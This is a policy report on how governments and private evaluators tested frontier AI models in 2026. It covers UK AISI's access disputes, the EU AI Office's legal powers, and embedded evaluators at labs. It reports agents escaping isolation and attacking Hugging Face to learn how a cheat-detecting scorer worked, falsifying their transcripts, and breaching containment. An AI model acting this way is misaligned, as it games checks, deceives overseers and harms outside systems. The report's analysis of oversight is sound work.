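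OpenAI's response is even less clear. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) counts the release of Opus 5.5 as Anthropic's second refusal in a month, but neither company had answered questions about the models of 22 September. OpenAI also declined to comment to Bloomberg. OpenAI's earlier cooperation over Astra is consistent with the official's claim about a policy for every new model if American agencies had finished testing Astra before the British began.

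No legal order to withhold the models has become public, but the companies had reason to take a request seriously. In June the government had used its export powers against Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic had shut off both models for a time. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that unnamed sources had told CNBC in July that the administration was deciding which organisations could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The White House said participation was voluntary.

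### Whether access resumed

Access resumed, at least for Anthropic's next major model. UK AISI's December report on monitoring AI systems includes a test of a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic introduced in November, about a month after the reported reversal. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which makes the institute's results harder to interpret.

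Anthropic and UK AISI had been cooperating closely before that launch. On 23 October they published their studies of the summer incident together. By then the institute had also tested Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, the two models that Anthropic had reportedly kept from it before release.

The Mythos 5.2 test does not show exactly what the White House conceded. UK AISI may have received the model only after American agencies had finished with it, so a milder form of the original policy could still be in force. One test also does not show that every developer has resumed sharing. UK AISI has tested OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra with its hacking safeguards off, which suggests continued cooperation, but the published results do not show whether it did so before release.

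### Two parties that can withdraw access

Bloomberg described UK AISI as the world's best-funded government-backed AI body. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release and with drawing excellent technical staff into government on lower salaries than companies pay. Despite its funding and expertise, UK AISI did not get access to Mythos 5.1 before launch. It could not become an ordinary customer either, because only American organisations were eligible.

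The institute can buy access to a public model, such as Opus 5.5, after launch. But a customer normally gets the model with its safeguards on and without the internal information that OpenAI and Anthropic supplied in 2025. By then, the developer has also already decided to release the model. A well-funded tester can do more with the access it gets, but funding cannot replace testing before launch.

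The British system had always had an obvious weakness in its dependence on the developer's consent. The dispute in September showed that the developer's own government can also object. UK AISI could have satisfied every company and still lost access for reasons unrelated to its work. The dispute did not stop it from publishing its unfavourable finding about GPT-6 Astra four days after Politico's report.

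The reported restriction probably did limited practical damage. It lasted weeks, and UK AISI had paused its riskiest hacking tests until 1 October anyway. A longer restriction would be much more serious, since nearly all the leading closed models come from American companies.

### The minister's defence of voluntary testing

The British government had once planned to legislate. SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* reports that the government agreed AI needed its own legislation and promised to consult on binding rules for companies developing the most powerful models. The government also promised to put the institute on a statutory footing, meaning that an act of Parliament would establish it. A minister could not then have abolished the institute by decision alone. But the stated aim of the change was to strengthen voluntary collaboration,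 and it would not by itself have required a company to hand over a model.

In February, AI minister Kanishka Narayan explained Britain's current approach to AI regulation in evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights for its inquiry, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). Baroness Chakrabarti, a committee member, pointed out that Britain requires approval for medicines before they go on sale but has no similar system for AI. Narayan replied that AI was much more like the internet than a medicine. Existing laws on matters such as privacy and discrimination apply to it, and regulators mostly check compliance after release. UK AISI also examines models early and helps developers reduce the risks. He called this combination an appropriate starting position.

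On 8 July Narayan told Parliament that UK AISI already received early access to recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that he also said legislation could eventually be part of the government's approach. By early August, after the institute's hacking test had reached real targets, the government had still not committed to replacing the voluntary system.

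Narayan's best argument was that companies had a good record of sharing their models, so a legal duty would add little. That argument became much weaker when Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 less than two months after he gave his evidence. On 23 September, the day after the new models came out, Narayan (2026) wrote to a parliamentary committee that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In October, Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover.

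### The case for a statute

Members of Parliament had begun to press for legislation before the White House request became public. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Narayan (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). She asked whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and how confident he was in the companies' own testing. Ten days later the Joint Committee on Human Rights published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). The committee wanted a new AI law and an oversight body "with teeth" (Woollacott, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, 2026).

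On 18 November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) made the most direct case for compulsory access. It praised UK AISI but listed the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in Britain's safety framework. The committee, which has members from three parties, had questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind on 13 October about their work with the institute, according to *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

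The committee also argued that voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee that a company will disclose an incident, or that anyone will act when UK AISI and the company disagree about a model's safety. It therefore also wanted safety evidence before release and a power to restrict or stop a model's deployment. It argued that decisions about acceptable risk belong to a government accountable to Parliament. A duty to submit models would do little on its own to ensure action when UK AISI and a company disagree, since the company could still release its model after a damning report.

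A statute could also make UK AISI more independent of the companies, because it would have less reason to worry that criticising a company's current model would lose it access to the next one. However, the committee's proposals would not reduce the institute's dependence on British ministers.

### Objections to a legal duty

The government's main objection to compulsory testing is that Britain has limited power over companies based elsewhere. Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds rejected the idea in a BBC interview on 6 December. He warned that Britain could lose access to technology developed overseas if it acted alone, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). A developer might launch a model in the United States and release it late in Britain, or not at all. British businesses would then go without a useful product, while criminals abroad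 could still use it against British targets.

Whether a company would leave the British market to avoid testing depends on how much it wants British customers and how burdensome the tests are. A short, predictable test would probably not drive many companies away. The EU already has legal powers over developers, and its much larger market gives it more leverage than Britain has.

The dispute with Washington suggests that a British testing law would have limits. A law requiring a test of any model offered to British customers would not have covered Mythos 5.1, which was available only to American organisations. It could have covered Opus 5.5, but Anthropic would then have faced a British duty to share the model and an American request to wait. The company could have delayed its British launch until the American review was over. If Washington had replaced the request with an export order, Anthropic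 could have obeyed both governments only by staying out of Britain. A British law would be most useful when the developer itself decides to refuse testing, but Britain needs an agreement with Washington when the refusal comes from the American government.

Companies might also cooperate less if the law specified what they had to share. A legal minimum might cover only the model and a few standard documents, far less than OpenAI shared in 2025, and company lawyers might discourage sharing more. Parliament could require deeper access, but it is difficult to write a law that makes engineers volunteer their doubts. This is a drawback of legislation, though the voluntary system provides no protection if a company stops sharing.

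*Getting the UK's legislative strategy for AI right*, from the Tony Blair Institute, opposed making UK AISI a regulator because that would threaten its position as a trusted technical body. It still saw a role for a narrow law on the most advanced AI, with technical details such as model access left to later rules. Such a law could avoid making UK AISI a regulator by giving a separate body the power to demand a model and then ask UK AISI to test it. Companies might still be more guarded with testers whose findings go to a regulator, but UK AISI would not have to punish companies it works with.

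Any law would also need to define what a developer must submit. The same model can be fairly harmless in a chat window and much more dangerous as an agent with passwords, internet access and permission to run programs. A law that covered just the base model could miss risks that appear only in the finished product, while one that covered every product and update could overwhelm the testers.

### Where the matter stands

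Burnham has moved closer to the critics on how dangerous AI is than on what to do about it. On 29 November the AI Security Institute (2026) sent him a letter warning, with great uncertainty, that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". He read part of it to a committee of MPs the next day and set out four principles: human control, transparency, independent verification and the use of AI for good. He told them that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks, possibly from inside the companies. According to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, people in the leading labs had told the prime minister that intervention was needed.

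He presented the principles as the start of an international conversation before Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, and did not announce a British duty to submit models. Six days later Reynolds ruled out acting alone. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee also wants an international convention on AI safety in 2027, but it wants domestic legislation as well. An agreement that included the United States could address the cause of September's dispute better than a British law could. Until such an agreement exists, UK AISI needs the developer's consent to test an unreleased American model, and the US government can ask the developer to refuse.

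## The EU AI Office: testing backed by law

The EU already has the kind of law that some British MPs want. Its AI Office, part of the European Commission, belongs to the international network and helped run the July 2025 hacking tests. It is the only member that can demand a model from a developer and fine the company for refusing. By early December 2026, four months after gaining these powers, the Office had sent formal questions to several developers but had fined nobody, and it does not appear to have published an evaluation of any particular company's model.

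### The powers and their dates

The Office supervises general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and run inside many products. Companies with the most advanced models have extra duties because these models may pose "systemic risks". The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists examples of these risks, including chemical and biological incidents, hacking, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

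| Power over general-purpose models | Article of the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Request documents and information | 91 |
| Evaluate a model | 92(1) |
| Appoint independent experts to do the evaluation | 92(2) |
| Demand access to the model, including its source code | 92(3) |
| Request measures to reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | 93 |
| Fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 101 |

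A company risks a fine if it ignores a request for information, answers misleadingly or refuses access, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

Developers' duties began on 2 August 2025, and the powers to enforce them began a year later. The EU amended the Act between those dates through the Digital Omnibus on AI, but this did not change when enforcement began. Companies generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before the duties began, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

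According to the Act's text on ai-act-law.eu, the Office must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, before it evaluates a model. It can then do so only if the information it has requested is not enough to judge whether a company is complying, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. The second ground is fairly broad, because the wording allows reasons other than a warning from the Office's scientific panel. Evaluation is not a routine step before release, and a company does not have to postpone a launch until the Office has tested the model.

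### How a compulsory evaluation would work

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure. It entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

The Commission first issues a decision that specifies the access it wants and the deadline. It can ask for the model's weights, the computers that host it, the ability to inspect and change the model's state while it runs, and everything else the company's own employees can use. The company must not impose technical limits that would seriously hamper the test. If employees have a version of the model without refusals, the Office could insist on using it. In 2025, UK AISI had to rely on OpenAI's goodwill for access to such a version.

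The Commission can also require the company to turn off logging of the testers' activity, which helps keep the test questions private.

Outside experts may run the evaluation. The Commission can choose them through an open call or a procurement procedure, or appoint members of its scientific panel directly. When it judges their independence, it must consider shared ownership, staff and resources, as well as any contracts with AI developers, including the developer's competitors, over at least the previous 12 months. The regulation does not automatically exclude an expert with such a contract. This is probably sensible, because a strict ban could rule out some of the people who know the work best. METR and Apollo Research, for example, have both tested models for leading developers.

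The company can object to an expert, but the Commission decides. Experts must keep sensitive information confidential. They could therefore have much deeper access than most outside testers but less freedom to publish what they find.

A fine takes longer because the Commission first opens proceedings, sends the company its preliminary findings and gives it at least 21 days to reply. In an emergency it can act before opening proceedings, and can keep a model off the market if there appears to be an infringement and a risk of serious damage.

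### The Code of Practice and outside evaluators

Evaluators appointed by the developers will probably do most of the outside testing under the Act. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives companies a way to show they comply with the Act, and the code's safety and security chapter covers the most advanced models.

The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, summarises the chapter's rules on outside testing. A company that signs must have qualified, independent external evaluators assess its model for systemic risk. It must give them adequate access, which can include:

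- the model's internal activity and the gradients used to train it
- logits, the raw scores from which the model chooses its next word
- its written reasoning
- the version with the fewest safeguards.

This list runs from black-box to white-box access, in Charnock and colleagues' terms. The Code's minimum of 20 business days for most evaluations is also long by the field's standards.

A company can skip the outside evaluators if the model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies with the Code, or if it cannot find qualified evaluators after reasonable efforts. According to the encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the company has to demonstrate that one of these exceptions applies. This is stricter than OpenAI's own framework, which leaves the decision to OpenAI.

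The first exception depends partly on whether the two models perform comparably on benchmarks, but benchmark performance is a weak guide to how a model behaves when it has a choice. Mythos 5.1 attacked outsiders far less often than Mythos 5 in UK AISI's simulations, and an increase in such attacks might not show up in benchmark scores. The second exception could matter a lot if there are too few good evaluators, especially since the Office hires from the same small group.

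An early draft of the Code gave the Office a larger role. The Decoder reported that the draft included the Office among the independent experts who could test the riskiest models before deployment.

Tech Policy Press lists who signed the Code:

| Position | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and others |
| Signed only the safety and security chapter | xAI |
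| Did not sign | Meta |

xAI has made the same commitment on outside testing as OpenAI, because the rules are in the chapter xAI signed. Meta still has to comply with the Act, but it must show the Office that it does so in another way.

### Staff, contracts and the scientific panel

The Office has a small team for this work. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the Office's evaluation unit. Agence Europe reported that 40 of the Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. UK AISI, which does not regulate companies, has more than twice as many technical staff.

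The Office buys some of the expertise it lacks from outside contractors. In 2025 it prepared to invite bids for €9.08 million of technical help, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. UK AISI spends more than that in two months. The work was split into six lots, with about €2 million for hacking, €1.8 million each for weapons risks and loss of control, and €1.2 million for harmful manipulation. That left roughly €2.3 million for the other two lots, which covered "sociotechnical" risks and software to evaluate AI agents. The final contract prices may differ.

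The research organisation FAR.AI leads the group that won the weapons lot. It will supply threat models, benchmarks and assessments of leading models, according to its announcement, *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*. Its partners include SaferAI, which scored the companies' safety frameworks in 2025, and SecureBio, which also has a contract to build biology tests for CAISI (SecureBio, 2026). European and American results may therefore be easier to compare, but a gap in SecureBio's methods could affect both.

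Technopolis Group, a consultancy, is developing tests for the sociotechnical risks to help enforce the Act. It earlier helped the Office prepare the Code of Practice, which sets out rules for complying with the Act.

The scientific panel, which the Commission appointed in June 2026, brings in 60 more experts, most of them academics. It has some formal influence over enforcement. A simple majority can send the Office an alert about a systemic risk, and a third of the members can propose that the Office request information from a developer, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The Office can refuse such a proposal.

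Some panel members helped write the rules or have ties to organisations that the Office pays. Yoshua Bengio, Markus Anderljung and Matthias Samwald were chairs or vice-chairs of the groups that drafted the Code's safety chapter. Another member, Adam Gleave, co-founded FAR.AI, which the Office pays. The European Commission publishes members' declarations of interest, so outsiders can at least see these ties. The field is so small that it would be hard to find 60 qualified people without such ties.

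The Commission evidently expects to need more evaluation capacity of its own. In July 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, announced a call to build up such capacity in Europe, aiming to have it running by 2027 (Virkkunen, in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*).

### The first requests

The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of the most advanced models got additional questions about their duties on systemic risk. The Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowing and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

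The Commission did not name the recipients. Virkkunen said the Commission had left out some developers because it was already in close dialogue with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). A company could therefore avoid formal questions, at least for a while, by cooperating informally.

The European Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic by 31 July, after both companies' agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, Reuters reported (Foo, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). The companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, which relays a report by Euronews. The scientific panel contributed questions. According to the Commission's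 *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the Office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had since changed.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

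It is unclear whether the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and, as lawyers have pointed out, both happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk properly. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also raises the question of whether the law covers models that escape from a test. If it does not, the Office would have little power over some of the risks that now worry UK AISI most, which arise while a company is still developing a model.

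The slow pace of enforcement is also a problem. Five months after OpenAI disclosed its incident, the Commission had not opened a case. OpenAI and Anthropic released several new models in that time, so any fine may concern testing practices that the companies have already changed.

### Legal power and voluntary access

The best argument for a legal power is that a developer cannot refuse. Events in the months before August show why the Commission wanted one. OpenAI gave it access to a new model, while Anthropic faced continued pressure to let EU institutions use Claude Mythos. Anthropic turned down a meeting with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. It did offer the agency the model. A Commission spokesperson said that once the Commission's powers began, it would make sure it got access to Mythos if needed,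 according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

UK AISI tested Mythos Preview that spring without any legal power to demand access. Its larger technical staff and its record of useful fault reports probably did more to win access than the prospect of a European law. There is no public evidence that the Office has since demanded access to Mythos or any other model, so the main advantage of having legal power remains untested.

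A legal demand would also have the same limits as a British testing law. The Act covers models that companies offer in the EU, so it would not cover a model reserved for American organisations. A European order could also conflict with an American export order.

The case against compulsion is that companies may tell an enforcer less. Information given to UK AISI may embarrass a company, but the Office could use the same information to support a fine. Other organisations also have reason to be cautious, because an evaluator or rival developer that volunteers documents for a case agrees that the accused company may get access to them. The Commission can black out business secrets, but the company's outside lawyers and technical experts may normally see the full versions.

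The public evidence that companies have become more guarded is thin. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers before the Office, describes its supervision before August as "very cooperative", but this describes the Office's approach, not how much companies disclosed. The insufficient documents from OpenAI and Anthropic are more suggestive. In the month the Office sent Anthropic formal questions, the company worked closely with UK AISI on the Mythos 5 incident, and UK AISI could read the model's full reasoning. This is not a fair comparison, though, because UK AISI had run that test itself and both sides needed to explain what had gone wrong.

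The Office is trying to keep some of the advantages of a voluntary system. Wilson Sonsini reports that the Office still holds "technical compliance dialogues" with developers. These may work well for routine questions about what the rules require. But a company that suspects it has broken the rules has much less reason to be frank, and the Office's public documents don't show a clear separation between the staff who advise and those who enforce.

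The Office also faces political pressure that an independent regulator might escape. It is part of the Commission, which negotiates trade with the United States and has been promoting Europe's "tech sovereignty". Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) warned that the new powers could worsen the EU's already tense relationship with American AI companies. The Commission may be tempted to go easy on those companies because the Trump administration has criticised the EU's digital rules, or to be tougher on them to help European competitors.

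Others are pressing for firm enforcement, including the European Data Protection Board and the EU's rights agency, according to Wilson Sonsini. Tech Policy Press reports that researchers and civil-society groups also urged the Commission to use its powers "with confidence and resolve". The Commission has shown that it will penalise an American company under its other digital laws, announcing an €890 million fine for Google for breaching the Digital Markets Act. Its delay over OpenAI and Anthropic may be due more to the doubts about the research exemption, or to a shortage of staff, than to pressure from Washington.

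## Private evaluators: public money, staff and places inside the labs

The EU AI Office relies on private evaluators, and UK AISI and CAISI also work with them. Some of these evaluators also test models for OpenAI and Anthropic, which promised in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside their labs with access like an employee's.

### Who the evaluators are and who pays

Outside evaluations usually happen because a developer agrees to them or commissions and pays for them, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). Either way, the developer mostly controls the terms.

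METR does not take payment from developers for its independent assessments, though it accepts free use of their models. Its access varies widely between assessments. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 before release through an API, the interface that lets a customer's software query a model. Anthropic also provided a small amount of information about the model's abilities. METR ran 38 of its hardest software tasks, and Mythos 5 solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. The tasks were too easy to measure the limits of the model's abilities. METR still concluded, partly from what Anthropic had told it, that Mythos 5 probably could not fully automate research projects lasting several weeks.

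METR had seen much more earlier in the year. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the risks from AI agents that developers use internally. In March, METR (2026) also described an exercise in which it attacked the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its agents. Anthropic received the full 26-page report, but only some of METR's staff could read even a redacted version. METR published more detailed findings in May.

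Other evaluators are more specialised. Apollo Research focuses on deceptive behaviour and Irregular on hacking. SecureBio, which tests for biological dangers, now evaluates models for Anthropic as well as doing contract work for CAISI and the EU AI Office. Having several clients makes SecureBio less dependent on any one of them, but it also means the EU AI Office gets technical help from an organisation that works with a company the office regulates.

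### Have the institutes enlarged the market?

The institutes create work for private evaluators by hiring or collaborating with them. The clearest figure is the €9.08 million that the EU AI Office plans to spend on technical help. UK AISI built its Zero Energy simulation with SpecterOps, and Scale AI developed the DualChem test with CAISI. A small firm can get steady work from an institute that needs a specialised test every few months.

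UK AISI's free Inspect framework also helps private evaluators. It saved Apollo Research months that it would have spent building its own. The framework makes it cheaper for new evaluators to start up, though it probably makes it harder for companies to sell testing software. Inspect has also led to at least one new private partner, Meridian Labs.

Institutes make it harder for private evaluators to hire staff, because both compete with AI developers for the same few experts. Jade Leung moved from OpenAI to UK AISI, and Collin Burns moved briefly from Anthropic to CAISI. Institutes could offset this by training newcomers who later join private firms, but that takes years.

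Government tests could also replace paid ones. A developer has less reason to pay for a test of its biological safeguards if UK AISI will do it with public money, though OpenAI and Anthropic have used both kinds of test. METR does not charge developers, so it has no fees to lose to an institute. It is more likely to compete with institutes for the few days of access that a developer allows before a launch.

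These examples suggest that the institutes have enlarged the market somewhat, and none shows a private evaluator losing a contract to a government. But the sums are small compared with what the industry plans to spend. Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity to evaluate advanced AI. That averages at least $200 million a year each, about 13 times CAISI's whole budget.

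### METR's investigation of OpenAI's agents

The best-documented case of an outside evaluator working inside a developer came before the September promises. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into a program by using one particular flaw. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but they found a way to leave messages in a shared software store, and hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face.

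OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to analyse what had happened, according to Fortune (2026). The resulting 91-page report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), appeared on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own 37-page account. OpenAI based its account partly on the outside investigation but did not show the account to the investigators before publishing it.

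The three investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises. The visit was originally planned for two days, from the evening of 29 July to the evening of 31 July. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice in August and supplied a larger set. In the end they had about 1,300 transcripts, with the agents' raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

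The investigators took no fee but used roughly $400,000 worth of free computing on OpenAI's models, which few evaluators could have paid for themselves. OpenAI also raised their rate limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Much of the trouble began with faulty tasks. ExploitGym's designers estimate that in roughly 30% to 40% of the target programs, an agent cannot break in through the intended flaw. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat, and within hours had worked out how to generate the "flag", the data meant to prove a successful break-in.

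The agents did not simply submit it, because they had concluded from a paper about ExploitGym that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that got the flag by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how this scorer worked so they could get around it. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never switched on such a check.

Some agents also learned to falsify their transcripts to show a different command from the one they had run. The investigators found this in about 7% of the transcripts. These were all small, obvious trials, but the investigators could not rule out better-hidden ones.

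An outside investigator who depends on the client for data needs a way to check whether the data are complete. Wijk and colleagues took a random sample of 100 messages from the board and tried to find the agent that wrote each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. The check would have exposed a large gap in the transcripts, but it could not detect messages missing from the board itself.

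The investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack and accounted for about 5% of the agents involved. These assistants produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, but they missed a large amount of data in one early chart and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. The investigators caught no deliberate lies but were not confident they would have noticed any. This is a serious weakness, and more time would have helped.

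**What OpenAI controlled.** The company set or influenced most of the limits of the investigation:

- **Dates.** OpenAI chose the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data came from the last week. Its agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and they went on to compromise more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.
- **Questions.** The parties agreed on seven questions, one of them added at OpenAI's request. They left out how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how its training had produced the behaviour, whether there was a wider pattern, and whether the company's response was adequate.
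- **The main model.** An internal research model accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. The investigators could not run it. OpenAI had deactivated it and stated that its own researchers could not use it either.
- **The text.** OpenAI could remove any non-public information. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, whereas the private version of the report had more than 100. It also commented on drafts, and the investigators changed some of the emphasis and tone in response.

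The investigators had some protection because they could describe the terms of the work and tell readers whether OpenAI had removed anything important. They wrote that it had not, apart from the redactions marked in the text. The report still contains plenty that is uncomfortable for OpenAI.

In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues described the pressure on private evaluators more openly than any institute has. They wrote that METR depends on good working relationships with companies, and that they knew a report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. These concerns affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, although they stood by their conclusions. UK AISI's staff probably face similar decisions.

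### The promises of September 2026

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the company's promise in an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the main passage. Amodei wanted every leading developer to give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and he committed Anthropic to doing so at once. The evaluators would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both how it trains models and the finished models. Kalkar and colleagues report that OpenAI made a similar commitment that month.

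Access during training could ease the time pressure that the institutes have faced since 2024. An evaluator working inside a company could report a fault months before launch and examine models that the company uses internally but never releases.

Anthropic first announced an evaluator on 18 September. Its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) names Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, to lead the work, which includes red-teaming models, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Embedded evaluators would be able to observe models during training, follow release decisions and speak directly to staff.

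On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) added METR and SecureBio and mentioned early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave the METR team company equipment and a place to work. The team's access to internal systems is close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors.

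Accenture is a strange choice of evaluator for Anthropic, which writes that evaluators should be independent, without equity in the company they evaluate or financial or operational dependence on it. Anthropic is paying Accenture, and the two were already business partners. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group, with about 30,000 Accenture staff to be trained on Claude. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, so it may not be strictly financially dependent on Anthropic, but it has a commercial reason to want its own customers to trust Claude.

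According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic acknowledged part of this problem, saying that money from a common pool or from government would be better than its own. Kalkar and colleagues propose a pool that companies would have to pay into, but companies could not choose their evaluators. An administrator would assign the work and pay for completed stages, whatever the evaluator concluded. The paper comes from people at evaluation organisations, who would benefit from guaranteed funding, but the proposal addresses the conflict of interest directly.

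All the evaluators Anthropic has named are private, and neither UK AISI nor CAISI is among them. The government connection Anthropic mentions is with the White House, whose Accord on Super Intelligence it signed. In the accord, companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. The institutes may still have influenced the promises indirectly, because their long-running work with both companies in 2025 made a permanent team easier to justify.

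METR's new position also complicates its planned review of UK AISI's July test. METR uses the institute's software, and six of its staff now work inside Anthropic, whose model attacked the real targets.

### Who decides what the public reads

A Reuters investigation of 13 October examined the dispute between AI companies and their independent evaluators over what the evaluators could make public. Kalkar and colleagues cite the investigation and consider the tension a threat to the evaluators' independence. Two days later, Anthropic announced that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. According to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), Anthropic cannot veto METR's risk analysis. It can, however, require METR to redact sensitive details.

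The first results appeared on 5 November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster.

METR was allowed to tell readers this, and it listed which important kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss. That is much better than undisclosed editing. But METR wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, so readers still have to trust its judgement about what that material shows.

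METR still disagreed with its host, Anthropic, despite the redactions. On the same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models in mid-July had been low. But METR thought those models might plausibly have crossed the threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning.

The table compares four of METR's projects in 2026.

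| Project | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot with four developers, February to March | Best internal models, with raw reasoning | No important redactions except any noted in the report |
| Test of Claude Mythos 5, June | API and a little company information | — |
| OpenAI's agents, July to August | About 1,300 transcripts and six days on site | OpenAI could redact; few important redactions |
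| Speed of research at Anthropic, October | Extensive internal data | Anthropic redacted most of the most informative evidence |

The pilot shows that deeper access does not always bring heavier redactions. The subject of the information probably matters more. Information about how fast a company's research is going is valuable to its competitors, while a transcript of an agent cheating on a test is mainly embarrassing. Evaluators may therefore find it hardest to publish evidence about the development of new models, which is what working inside the labs is supposed to let them see.

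Gyges doubts that METR can be a real check on Anthropic. He argues that METR has too few staff and too many personal connections to the industry, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has given METR. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable ties would have to step aside from an audit.

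He wrote this in September, before METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the threshold. That disagreement counts against the suggestion that METR will approve whatever it is shown. His point about authority is harder to answer. Amodei compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors whom regulators place in banks, but a bank cannot dismiss them. Anthropic has made a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break but gives weaker protection than a law.

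### Standards that evaluators wrote for themselves

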